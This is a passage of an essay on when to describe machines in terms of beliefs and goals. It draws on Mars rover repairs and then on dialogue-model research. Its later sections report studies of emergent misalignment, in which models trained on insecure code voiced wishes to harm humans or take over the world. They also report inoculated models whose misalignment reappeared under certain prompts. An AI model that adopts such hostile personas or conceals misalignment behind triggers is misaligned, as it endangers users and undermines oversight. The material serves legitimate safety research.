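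A passenger may be satisfied with the explanation "It stopped to let the pedestrians cross" even if the car detected only the painted crossing and not the pedestrians. A tester needs to know which it detected, because a car that detects only the paint will not stop for someone who crosses elsewhere. If a car fails to stop, a mechanic has to find out whether the camera, the software or the brakes were at fault, and he cannot learn that from the car's supposed wish to protect pedestrians. He may still find that wish useful as a statement of what the repaired car should do.

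### Whether truth should decide instead

Some readers will object that this approach puts convenience before truth. They think people should accept the true description of a system, and that a description's usefulness is at best a sign that it is true. Thomas Bontly raises a related objection that proportionality reflects how people use language rather than the causal relation itself.

The objection is right that a purpose can't make a claim true. Eronen stresses that once somebody has chosen the variables, whether one depends on the other is an objective matter. Nobody's interests could make Sophie peck at a blue target. But "red" and "scarlet" are both true descriptions, as are those in terms of the rook and the transistors, so we need a purpose to choose between them. Asking for the whole truth doesn't help, because the chess computer's opponent would run out of time before he had read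 it.

Descriptions that are useful but false are harder to deal with. The map of the London Underground distorts distances and directions, yet passengers find it more useful than an accurate one. Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs credits people with slightly more than they know. In both cases, the user can rely on a narrower claim that is true. A passenger trusts the map for the order of stations and where lines meet, but doesn't use it to estimate walking distances. An observer can likewise rely on an intentional description to predict choices within the range where it works.

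Someone whose purpose is to find out whether a system really has beliefs needs more than an accurate prediction of its next move. Eronen proposes that ascribed beliefs are real causes if they predict behaviour extensively, if people can detect them in several independent ways, and if interventions on them change behaviour. This test is stricter than the usefulness criterion, but it doesn't require finding a sentence written in the brain.

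### Matching descriptions to purposes

Certifying safety and assigning responsibility usually call for more than one description. An inspector who certifies a car has to vouch for how it will behave in situations nobody has observed. He can't tell from a good record where the car will stop working properly, so he needs to know how its parts produce its behaviour and to test them near their limits. An intentional description can still suggest tests, such as checking what the car does when breaking a rule would be the quickest way to its destination.

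Responsibility depends largely on what people knew and intended, so an investigator needs an intentional description of the people involved. The same language can mislead when applied to the machine. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could describe an accident as if the car had acted like a human driver, and so draw attention away from the car's designers. An investigator can avoid this by establishing in mechanical terms what went wrong in the car, and then asking who knew that it could go wrong.

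The table assumes a system complex enough for an intentional description to meet the usefulness criterion.

| Purpose | Description to start with | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a choice | Intentional | It needs little information, and the choice is often easier to predict than the movements that carry it out. |
| Repair a fault | Design, then physical | The design shows what each part should do, and physics explains why one of them doesn't. |
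| Change behaviour | Intentional for rewards and reasons, design for settings, mechanistic for rewiring | The description has to include something that the person can change. |
| Certify safety | Mechanistic, with tests near the limits | Rare errors are costly, and past success doesn't show where the working range ends. |
| Explain to a user | Intentional, with the mechanism where it affects what the user can rely on | People like to hear about goals, but goals alone may hide a limitation. |
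| Assign responsibility | Intentional for the people, mechanistic for the machine | The answer depends on what people knew and intended, and on what the machine did. |

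## The planetary rover

Engineers who look after a rover on Mars can send it commands, change its software and experiment with a copy on Earth, but they can't push it out of the sand or fit a new wheel. They have published unusually detailed accounts of their attempts to rescue rovers, including failed ones. Many of these accounts come from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rovers for NASA. Most concern repair, which is listed in the table of purposes under design and physical descriptions, but a rover that picks its own path also makes some choices that an observer can try to predict.

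### Spirit in soft soil

In April 2009, the rover Spirit was driving past an eroded volcano called Home Plate when it broke through a thin crust into loose sand. *A Dynamic Model for Assessing Rover Mobility* (Arvidson, 2010) reports that the sand partly or almost completely buried four of the six wheels, and that a rock may have been propping up the rover's underside. The right front wheel had stopped working about three years earlier. In JPL's *Spirit Six Years of Roving Mars*, project manager John Callas compares the site to a "perfectly camouflaged" tiger trap, because Spirit had driven on such terrain before without trouble. *Spirit Mars Rover Mission* (Arvidson and Bell, 2010) reports that the crust was rich in sulfates, which water in the soil had probably dissolved and then left near the surface.

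The engineers' main measure of the problem was wheel slip. Zhou, Arvidson and colleagues (2013), in *Simulations of Mars Rover Traverses*, define it for a driven wheel as

slip = 1 − *v* ÷ (*r* × *ω*)

where *v* is the wheel's forward speed, *r* its radius and *ω* the rate at which it turns. Slip is 0 for a wheel that rolls perfectly and 1 for a wheel that spins on the spot. Spirit's was between 0.95 and 0.98. Its wheels were about 26 centimetres across, so a full turn that should have carried it 82 centimetres carried it between 1.6 and 4.1.

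A wheel moves forward by pushing soil backwards, and the soil resists only up to its shear strength. Engineers commonly write this as

*τ* = *c* + *σ* tan *φ*

where *c* is the soil's cohesion (how well the grains stick together), *σ* is the pressure on it and *φ* is an angle that measures the friction between grains. A crust has cohesion, but loose sand has very little. When the wheel pushes harder than the sand can resist, the sand gives way, and the spinning wheel digs it out from underneath itself. The wheel then sits deeper and has more sand to push through, so it needs more grip than before. Driving harder therefore tends to bury it.

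The classical equations for wheels and soil also apply only within limits. Zhou and colleagues cite tests that support them when slip is below 80 per cent and the wheel sinks by less than half its radius. Spirit had exceeded the slip limit, and its deepest wheels had exceeded the sinking limit, so experiments with real vehicles were a better guide than calculation.

JPL filled a box with about 2.7 tons of powdery soil and drove a test rover in it. In July 2009, the engineers tried a forward arc to the right to see whether the rover would pivot around its dead wheel. Six days later, they compared different orders for turning the wheels to steer, since each turn could dig a wheel further in. JPL's *Second Test Rover Added to Driving Experiments* describes a lighter rover, with no arm or scientific instruments, that the engineers added because the main test rover weighed more on Earth than Spirit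 did on Mars. They repeated the same drives with both. In October, they rehearsed the escape for five days. JPL's *Team Runs Operational Test to Prepare for Extracting Spirit* explains that the drivers judged each move only from the data the test rover sent back, as they would have to with Spirit.

The escape failed. The first attempt on Mars stopped in less than a second because, according to Student Life's *Mars rover on its last wheels* (2009), "Spirit determined" that it was tilting too far. The verb is harmless, but an engineer can instead describe a comparison between a tilt reading and a set limit, and can change the limit. In November a second wheel stopped working. Later drives went better, but winter was coming and the solar panels would soon supply too little power for driving. NASA decided to use the remaining drives to improve the rover's tilt. Spirit leaned slightly south and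 the winter sun would be in the north, so raising its rear or its left side would put more light on the panels. In January 2010, JPL's *NASA's Mars Rover Spirit Starts a New Chapter* announced that Spirit would become a stationary science platform.

The physical description did not free the rover, but it showed the team what they could still usefully do. Karl Iagnemma, an engineer at MIT, told MIT News that a better understanding of how wheels and soil interact might have prevented the accident.

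A mental-state model, in which Spirit wanted to go south and wrongly believed that the ground was firm, would have added very little. The people who planned the drive, not Spirit, held that false belief. It explains why they chose the route, but it doesn't help decide which wheel to turn next.

### Curiosity's wheels

Curiosity is almost five times as heavy as Spirit, but the aluminium skin of its wheels is only 0.75 millimetres thick, the thinnest that anyone could machine. Rankin, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage*, explain that the designers had to save mass and limit the load on the suspension during landing. The designers expected the wheels to keep working despite damage. But in October 2013, after less than 4 kilometres of driving, the team found holes and cracks appearing much faster than expected.

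JPL convened 13 specialists, who found two main causes of the wheel damage. Curiosity was driving over pointed rocks embedded in the ground, which earlier rovers had not encountered at their landing sites. Its software also turned every wheel at the same speed, whatever each wheel was rolling over.

Toupet, Biesiadecki and colleagues (2019), in *Terrain-adaptive wheel speed control on the Curiosity Mars rover*, explain why turning all six wheels at the same speed can damage them. A wheel that climbs over a rock has further to travel than the five wheels on flat ground. If it turns no faster than they do, it falls behind, and they push it into the rock. A sharp tip can then fit between the treads and puncture the wheel's skin. Suppose, to simplify, that one front wheel is climbing a 45-degree face. For every centimetre the rover moves forward, that wheel has to roll 1 ÷ cos 45° ≈ 1.41 centimetres.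 It can't exceed its maximum speed, so the other five have to slow to about 71 per cent of that speed.

The remedy was new software that makes this adjustment continuously. Curiosity has no sensors for the forces on its wheels, and it can measure slip from camera images only about once a metre. But it can measure how its body is rotating and how its suspension is bending. From these measurements, the software calculates which way each wheel is moving, which gives the angle of the ground under it, and then the speed at which the wheel would roll without slipping. In tests on Earth, the software reduced the force on the leading wheels by 19 per cent and on the middle wheels by 11 per cent. On Mars, over 149 drives, the wheel motors drew 18.7 per cent less current, an indirect measure of how hard they were working. Drives took about 10 per cent longer.

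The drivers changed their habits too. For a time they kept most drives under 30 metres, because they couldn't pick out dangerous rocks in the images beyond that distance. They formally restricted Curiosity's use of its own navigation software. They also drove backwards as much as possible, which spared the front and middle wheels, but stopped prioritising this after tests showed that turning the rover round wore the wheels enough to cancel the benefit.

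By August 2021, after 26 kilometres, Curiosity had four broken treads across all its wheels. An earlier forecast was 14 on a single wheel after 24 kilometres. Rankin and colleagues mainly credit careful steering around sharp rocks. They also credit the new software, but admit that its effect is hard to separate from that of easier ground. They gave up a model that predicted damage from the type of terrain because it kept overpredicting damage. Engineers could act on the diagnosis more directly when designing Perseverance. They more than doubled the skin's thickness and gave each wheel 48 treads instead of 19, and the team saw no damage in the first eight months.

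The diagnosis was physical, but most of what the engineers could change was the design of the software and the routes. They didn't need a mental-state description for either the diagnosis or the changes. The description "It wants to reach the mountain and doesn't care about its wheels" would have correctly predicted that Curiosity would keep driving over sharp rocks, but engineers could not have used it to work out that they should slow the five wheels that weren't on the rock.

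### Spirit's memory fault

Five years before it sank into the sand, Spirit nearly became useless even though no part had broken. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves and Neilson, reconstructs the fault one sol (Martian day) at a time.

On 21 January 2004, Spirit's signal to Earth through its main antenna cut out 14 minutes early. The team blamed bad weather at the receiving station in Canberra. They then asked for a "beep", a short signal with no data, which Spirit sends through a smaller antenna that doesn't need aiming. A beep came back, so Spirit could still receive and carry out commands. When the main antenna missed its next session, the engineers suspected that it was pointing the wrong way. But that afternoon, an orbiting spacecraft also received nothing from Spirit's UHF radio. A badly aimed main antenna could not explain this, because the UHF radio uses a separate antenna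 that doesn't need aiming.

The next sol, an orbiter picked up 2 minutes and 20 seconds of filler code. Spirit had woken on time and switched on the radio, but nothing on board had sent it any data. Later a beep got through at 7.8125 bits per second, a command rate that Spirit's software selects only after certain serious faults. Project manager Pete Theisinger told reporters that "the spacecraft thinks it's in the fault side of the tree".

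On the third sol, the team received readable data showing that the computer had been restarting repeatedly. It was designed to wait 15 minutes before the first restart, 15 before the second and an hour before the third, and then to repeat the pattern. The batteries were low and the electronics were warm, as if Spirit had stayed on all night. The engineers ordered it to shut down and asked for a beep fifty minutes later, and were dismayed to receive one because it meant Spirit was still on.

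Spirit sent a full session of live data to an orbiter but no recorded data, which it stores in flash memory, the kind that keeps its contents when the power is off. It was also loading alternate copies of its software at each restart, so a damaged copy was an unlikely cause. The remaining possible causes were the flash memory, the file system that organises it and the software that reads it.

On the fourth sol, the engineers used a command to start the computer without the flash file system, which they called "crippled mode". They then ordered a shutdown, asked for two beeps and heard neither. This time they wanted silence, because it indicated that the rover had shut down. The test intervened on a single suspected cause and gave them back control of the rover.

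The fault turned out to lie in how the file system handled deleted files. Each time the computer started, it built an index of the files in its working memory. Deleting a file changed the first character of its name but left its entry in the index. The memory required therefore depended on the largest number of files that had ever existed in each directory, and Spirit was carrying thousands left over from its flight to Mars. Two wrong settings made this much worse:

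- One allowed the index to keep taking memory from the common supply, with no limit.
- The other determined what happened when the supply ran out. The software suspended the task that had asked for more memory, when it should have reported an error and carried on.

A monitoring program treated the suspended task as a serious fault and restarted the computer, which then rebuilt the same index and ran out of memory again. The Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory* reported more than 130 restarts. The suspended task also kept a lock on the file system, so the program that sent recorded data couldn't read that data, and the shutdown program waited forever. One fault had thus caused both the rover's silence and its failure to shut down at night.

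The engineers deleted the old files, then erased and rebuilt the file system, and Spirit resumed normal work on sol 33. In April they sent new software that removed the entries of deleted files, limited how long the shutdown program would wait, and started crippled mode automatically after repeated restarts. They thought the correct design was to give the index a fixed amount of memory, but decided that testing this change would take too long for a rover with a limited life.

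Calling Spirit confused would not have helped the team find the fault. The word fits the missed sessions, the repeated messages and the failure to sleep, but it would fit equally well if the cause were a loose cable or a dying battery, so it gives no reason to test one part before another. The team made progress by asking which parts had to be working to produce each symptom. A beep, for example, needs the small antenna but not the flash memory, and describing the rover as confused leaves out that information.

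Theisinger's remark was more useful because it had a definite meaning. To "think it's in the fault side of the tree" meant that a particular routine had run and changed the data rate, so he could infer that the power supply and the radio were working. After each unplanned restart, Spirit's software no longer had a record of where its main antenna was pointing. When it next tried to use the antenna, it declared a radio fault, although the radio was fine. Someone could fairly have made the more specific claim that Spirit wrongly believed its radio had failed. But the restarts caused this false belief, so correcting it would not have fixed whatever was causing the restarts.

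A design description can also mislead if it describes what engineers intended instead of what they built. The team had assumed that the number of files could never exceed a fixed limit and that the file system freed the memory used by deleted files. A test on Earth had recorded the memory running down, but nobody analysed the data at the time. The engineers had to find out what they had actually told the system to do. One of them, Roger Klemm, said in a press report reposted by Information Security News that the operating system was doing "exactly what we'd told it to do".

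In 2009, Spirit again failed several times to save data in its flash memory. In *Team Continues Analyzing Spirit Computer Reboots and Amnesia Events*, JPL called this "amnesia", a convenient label for the symptom, while saying that the cause was unknown.

### A rover that picks its own path

Intentional descriptions are more useful for a rover that is working properly and has a destination. Perseverance can find its own way between waypoints, the fixed locations at which it takes up new instructions. It does so in a loop:

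1. Its cameras take pairs of images of the ground ahead.
2. Software matches points between the two images, works out how far away each point is and builds a map of heights.
3. The software compares possible paths across the map and chooses one that leads towards the waypoint.
4. The rover drives along that path, takes more images and updates the map.

According to ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control For Two Days*, Perseverance can process images and plan while it is moving. The rover drove 210 metres this way on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, with its software navigating between waypoints. NASA's animation of the second drive shows a white height map, a blue circle for a waypoint and black lines fanning out in front of the rover. The caption describes the lines as the path options the rover "is considering".

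Suppose someone watching a drive like this sees the rover swing wide of a dark patch on level ground and says, "It takes that shadow for a rock and is going round it." This is a good description because it lets the observer predict, without knowing the software, that the rover will turn back towards the waypoint once it has passed the patch, and that it may drive straight across the same place when the sun has moved. A table of the rover's past turns would support neither prediction.

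The mistake has a mechanical explanation. A shadow has no height, so an accurate map would show flat ground, but a dark patch may have too little visible texture for the software to match points reliably. In an invented example, the cameras are 2 metres above the ground, and a point on the ground 10 metres away shifts by 40 pixels between the two images. Distance is inversely proportional to this shift. If the software mismatches the point and measures a shift of 44 pixels, it places the point on the same line of sight but 9.1 metres away, where the line is still above the ground. The map then shows a bump 18 centimetres high.

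An engineer can replace each mental term in the observer's description with something in the software. A planner typically uses a cost function to choose among paths. This formula adds up factors such as a path's length, slope and closeness to obstacles.

| What an observer might say | What an engineer can put in its place |
|---|---|
| It thinks there's a rock there. | Some cells of the height map are higher than their neighbours. |
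| It wants to get to that spot. | The commands contain the coordinates of a waypoint. |
| It would rather go round than over. | The path over those cells costs more than the detour. |
| It has changed its mind. | New images altered the map, and a different path now costs least. |

The engineer can do this because people wrote the software and named its variables. The replacements are also more exact. A planner can find a bump without any concept of a rock, just as Dennett's thermostat has no concept of heat. Saying "it thinks there's a rock" might also wrongly suggest that the rover would want to drill into it. With the cost function, the engineer can also predict close cases that the observer can't, such as whether the rover will drive over a bump of 10 centimetres or go round it.

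The mental terms did have content, since their replacements still include a destination and a map that can be wrong, and the path depends on both. If an engineer deleted the false bump from the map and ran the planner again, the detour should disappear. This makes Fodor's claim that beliefs are inner causes easier to check for a rover than for a person.

The mental terms can also help the engineer. If the rover detours around a shadow, it might have a false belief about the ground, or it might be too timid about real but trivial bumps. The engineer would correct a false belief by improving the mapping, and timidity by changing the cost function. Both produce the same detour, so she has to look at the map to tell them apart, but the distinction helps her know what to look for.

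### How the team talks and moves

The sociologist Janet Vertesi spent more than two years observing the team that ran Spirit and its twin, Opportunity. Her conference paper *Seeing like a rover* describes how team members treated the rovers as human in some ways and also took on characteristics of the rovers. A later journal article with the same main title examines how scientists and engineers used images and their own bodies to decide where and how the rovers should move.

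The Space Review quotes Vertesi's book. Team members gestured with their bodies to suggest digging trenches with the rovers' wheels. Some felt the rovers' mechanical problems as aches and pains. Vertesi noticed this in herself, as "a kind of posture or stiffness" that went with each rover's faults, such as Spirit's stuck wheel and Opportunity's stiff shoulder joint.

Most of this isn't about beliefs or goals, though it can look at first like an intentional description taken to extremes. A person who holds one shoulder stiff while reaching for an imaginary rock is working out what the rover's arm can reach. Her movements convey a design description, including the faults that have changed the design since launch. This may well be quicker than reading out joint angles, and everyone in the room can see what she is proposing.

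That matters because no single driver decides where a rover goes. Its movements result from large group interactions, as Vertesi (2019) points out in *Seeing Like a Rover*. Her journal article argues that the shared gestures also help maintain the team's social order. Such observation is good evidence of how people plan together, but it can't show that the plans would have been worse without the gestures, since Vertesi had no comparison team that worked without them.

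The talk also expresses attachment. In The Space Review's *NASA's Mars rovers could inspire a more ethical future for AI*, Vertesi recalls engineers in tears when dust storms threatened the rovers. She distinguishes this from anthropomorphism and attributes it to a sense of care that grows out of daily work and shared responsibility. Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004) quotes the mission manager, Jennifer Trosper, saying during the memory fault that it was as if the team had "a patient in re-hab". By then her colleagues had traced the trouble to the flash memory. People can evidently describe a machine as a patient to reporters while treating it as a file system in their work, and Trosper's metaphor does not seem to have hindered the repair.

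### A route planned by a language model

Human planners normally study the terrain and sketch Perseverance's route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For the rover's two drives in December 2025, JPL gave this job to Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic that can interpret images as well as text and is best known for conversation.

According to NASA, the model analysed high-resolution images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, outcrops, hazardous boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says Claude wrote the commands for the rover. NASA also refers to the AI's "instructions", so the two accounts may describe the same output. Perseverance's own navigation software, rather than the waypoints or commands, steered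 the rover round each rock during the drive.

Before sending the commands to Mars, JPL's engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA says this was to make sure the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software, which is mainly a design check. The physical evidence came from slope data before the drive and from the rover's own measurements of the ground during it. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the drive on 10 December took two and a half hours, and NASA's map shows that the rover followed the planned route closely.

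Two successful drives show that the method can work, but not how often it would fail or whether Claude's routes are better than those of human planners. NASA's account doesn't compare the two. The checks would also catch some errors more easily than others. If Claude overlooked a boulder, the boulder should appear in the rover's height map as the rover approached. But a height map records the shape of the ground, not its strength, and a crust like the one that trapped Spirit could look level. For soft ground, the team would therefore depend more on the judgement of the route's planner, whether a person or a model.

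The engineers could check Claude's waypoints as they would a colleague's, without a theory of what Claude believed about the terrain. They would need such a theory only to explain why it had chosen a bad waypoint or to predict what it would do with the next image. An engineer can open the height map and find the faulty cells if the rover's own software mistakes a shadow for a bump. If Claude mistakes a patch of sand for bedrock, she can move the waypoint, but she can't correct the mistake inside the network in the same way, because nobody has written and labelled a map there.

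## What beliefs and goals explain in a dialogue model

When a dialogue model gives a bad answer, its developers have no guide to what each part of the network does, but they have its parameters and can record every number it computes between the question and the reply. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that they can come close to knowing exactly what the system is doing and what it would do under other conditions, which nobody has ever known about a brain.

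Suppose a tenant asks a dialogue model to write a letter in her landlord's name confirming that she has paid her rent, and it refuses. A network with 100 billion parameters performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a refusal of 100 tokens takes about 20 trillion operations. Even if she could read every operation, she would learn only that the words of the refusal came out as the most probable, and she still wouldn't know what to change. The explanation "It thinks I'm forging the letter" is more useful. If that explanation is right, the model should help once she explains that her landlord asked her for a draft to sign, and should still refuse if she only rewords the request.

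Chalmers sees three weaknesses in an explanation that mentions only the algorithm. People may be unable to follow it, it leaves out why the system acted as it did, and it may miss generalisations. He accepts that it will often give better predictions than an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals, and he thinks both are worth having.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives a much shorter design description, in which a language model trained on human ratings generates likely words that the raters would approve of. That description is true of every reply, but to predict the reply to the tenant, someone has to work out which words raters would approve of after a request like hers. The easiest way is to ask what a helpful and honest assistant would say.

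### Learning from what people wrote

Human psychology is a promising guide because people wrote the text that the network learned to predict. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story that a network completed before it was trained as an assistant. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but doesn't know that he wants it too. In the network's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, the network needs some model of what each character wants and knows.

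An invented example shows how training encourages this. A story in the training text reads, "Anna put the key in the drawer and went out. Ben moved it to the jar. Anna came back and looked for the key in the drawer." A network that tracks only the key might give the last word a probability of 0.05, while one that also tracks what Anna has seen might give it 0.9. Encoding the word takes −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.3 bits in the first case and −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits in the second. Training therefore favours tracking what Anna has seen, and a large collection of stories and arguments contains many words that are easier to predict in this way. A narrower rule, such as that characters look where they last put things, would also help here, so the network need not acquire a general grasp of belief.

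After this first stage, the network can continue text in the manner of many characters. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that further training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and that its traits largely determine how the product behaves. This is the persona selection model. They say the idea isn't original to them, and they don't know how complete an account it gives.

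On this view, an assistant should sometimes show human habits that nobody trained into it. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer mentioned "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These anecdotes give this view some support, but a system that only copied common human phrases might produce the same sentences. The view would have better support if the persona's character predicted behaviour in situations unlike those in the model's training.

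### Network, persona or product

To make such predictions, an observer has to decide what the beliefs and goals belong to. Shanahan warns against ascribing them to the network. When asked which country is south of Rwanda, a language model will probably answer "Burundi", but knowing that this word is likely to come next is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He compares the answer to completing "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", where the only fact to know is which word comes next. He allows that a network stores knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

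Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole dialogue system has beliefs. For a simple one, he answers no, because it can't check what it says against the world and correct itself. He considers everyday talk of what such a system "knows" harmless if everyone understands it as shorthand. In 2022, he granted that the intentional stance becomes more compelling when a system consults outside sources. Many current products search the web and run programs, so his reason for answering no is weaker for them, though it applies to the bare network as much as before.

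Ascribing beliefs to the whole product is still awkward, because the product can argue to one user that the Earth is flat and teach geology to another. In 2023 Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested describing a dialogue model as role-playing a character. An observer can then use ordinary psychological words for the character without applying them to the network. Marks and colleagues make the same distinction. They say it is sensible to ascribe beliefs to the Assistant, as readers do to a character in a story, though it may be unwise to ascribe them to the network.

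Marks and colleagues also describe a case in which a finding of dishonesty depends on whose beliefs and goals we examine. A company trains its model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might produce a persona that knows the results and lies. Or, whenever the Olympics come up, it might switch to a persona whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case no persona is lying, but the product still misleads the user, and an investigator who looked only for a dishonest persona would miss it.

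In a conversation, an observer should normally ascribe beliefs and goals to the persona, because changing the persona changes the replies even when the network stays the same. A design description suits the network better. What the product can find out or do also depends on the search tools, filters and instructions around the network, and on the people responsible for them.

Two observations by Marks and colleagues test this division. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it behaved like a plain text predictor and produced the rest of a computer file in which those words might have appeared. In the other test, a user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem if a coin came up heads and a harmful task if it came up tails, then broke off just before the result. The network continued the user's message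 with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of this test, the network before assistant training usually gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced text that wasn't the Assistant's, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle which explanation is right.

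### Whether characters add minds

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that many characters in conversations with language models plausibly do have beliefs, desires and intentions, and that talk of these states is more than a convenient fiction. They assume, without defending it, Dennett's view that mental states are real patterns. They therefore ask whether the best compressed account of a conversation includes a mind for the character as well as one for the user.

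Keeling and Street first consider a case where they conclude that a character has no mind of its own. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons, she as the Ruthless Queen and he as Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will do from her desire for order at court, but he can predict it equally well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her ideas about how the Queen behaves. Keeling and Street prefer the second explanation because it assumes only two minds, those of the players, instead of four. It also works when somebody steps out of character to argue about the rules.

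If the network were an actor like Roberta, the same reasoning would imply that a dialogue model's persona has no mind. Keeling and Street deny that the network is such an actor. They cite the computer-file result as evidence that it has no coherent psychology outside conversations, and they point out that several models may contribute to a single character. Another way to deny the character a mind is to say that the user imagines it, but users can test their predictions about an assistant. If two users disagree about whether it will refuse a request, they can ask it and find out. In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck, alone on an island, treats a volleyball called Wilson as a friend. If a second castaway made his own guesses about Wilson's thoughts, nothing the ball did would bring the two men into agreement.

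The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that the lasting companion is an illusion, because one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the conversation, not in any one model. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men play in turn.

Their comparison with Wilson is a convincing reason to use an intentional description. Their denial that the network is an actor is less convincing, because the coin-flip result could mean that the network has preferences too. They also argue from examples rather than measurements, so they haven't shown how much shorter or more accurate an account becomes when it includes the character's mind. They accept that including the character's mind sometimes adds nothing. If a user types "You are a pirate", that instruction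 and the network's training to predict text explain the pirate talk well enough. They don't claim that characters are conscious.

### Insecure code and a hostile assistant

Some of the strongest evidence for such predictions comes from an accidental discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they further trained well-behaved models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic replies to ordinary questions unrelated to code. According to Marks and colleagues, the models expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault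 to general misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of character would give a given answer to a given request. They think training on that answer makes the Assistant more like that character. The invented numbers below illustrate this reasoning for a character who repeatedly puts flaws into code when nobody asked for them.

| Character | Probability at the start | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Probability after one flaw | Probability after two |
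|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and careful | 97% | 2% | 66% | 8% |
| Careless | 2% | 20% | 14% | 17% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 20% | 75% |

Each character's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance that the character would write a flaw. The malicious character soon becomes the most probable, and it will be hostile on other subjects too. But if the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson, all three characters are about equally likely to write it. Their probabilities then stay about the same, which explains why the educational version has no effect.

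The result depends on the estimates. If careless programmers were as likely as malicious ones to produce these flaws, carelessness would remain the more likely explanation, and we should expect sloppy answers instead of hostile ones. The arithmetic is also not a literal model of training. Thousands of examples would make malice almost certain, but models trained in this way give hostile answers only some of the time. Marks and colleagues themselves think it too strong to say that further training only updates probabilities.

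Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, so the question about character explained their result only afterwards. But the same explanation also fits quite different cases. Models that learned to use archaic names for birds also began to say that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Marks and colleagues also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who increased the number of descriptions of badly behaved AIs in a network's original training text. The resulting assistant behaved worse, while increasing the number of descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better.

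### Asking for the bad code

Developers can use the same reasoning to limit the damage. In inoculation prompting, they add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when they use the model. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying with one praised for playing a bully in the school play.

Tan and colleagues tested four such prompts on the insecure-code problem in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). A general prompt and one that mentioned insecure code both protected the model from emergent misalignment, but an irrelevant phrase and a placebo worded much like the insecure-code prompt did not. The protection therefore came from what the prompt said about the behaviour. This is good evidence on the question about character, because what the model learned changed with the apparent reason for writing the code.

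Inoculation can also hide a problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues used training data that made models identify as Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, 11 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned. The researchers then inoculated models with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might. These models gave misaligned answers only 2 per cent of the time when they had no special instructions, but 13 per cent of the time under some test prompts. When they were given the inoculation prompt again, they identified as Hitler 90 per cent of the time.

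Another of their results is harder to explain this way. They inoculated models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The later instruction "Adopt a HHH LLM character", where HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless, made the answers significantly worse. A person who understood that instruction would have behaved better. However, both instructions involve adopting a character, and they share some words.

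### Rival explanations

That result suggests that a network may respond to how closely a prompt resembles its training as well as to what the prompt asks for. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the contexts in which a model learned to misbehave. Prompts that negated the inoculation instruction often still produced the misbehaviour, although this varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a network's internal activity under different prompts. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced activity closer to that of the inoculation context, and this similarity predicted the effect better than comparisons of the text alone.

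*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) generalises this approach and objects to explaining emergent misalignment by treating language models as people. It argues that researchers should ask how similarly the network already represents the training examples and the later behaviour before the harmful training. This may be a rival to the persona explanation or part of its mechanism, since the network could represent malicious code and hostile remarks similarly because the same sort of character produces both. The two approaches make different predictions in cases such as the negated instruction, where similarity gives the better prediction. But researchers need access to the network's internal activity to use similarity, whereas anybody can ask what sort of person would write such code.

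*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation in its subtitle, that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. Erosion alone doesn't explain why training on secure code, which is just as narrow, leaves a model's behaviour intact. It also doesn't explain the 38 states, because safety training has nothing to do with the number of states in the union.

Another possibility is that harmful training damages the network's ability to keep characters distinct, rather than moving the Assistant towards a harmful character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a network on harmful answers while making it preserve its other characters' answers to a questionnaire. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, this damage could not be the whole explanation.

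### Traits inside the network

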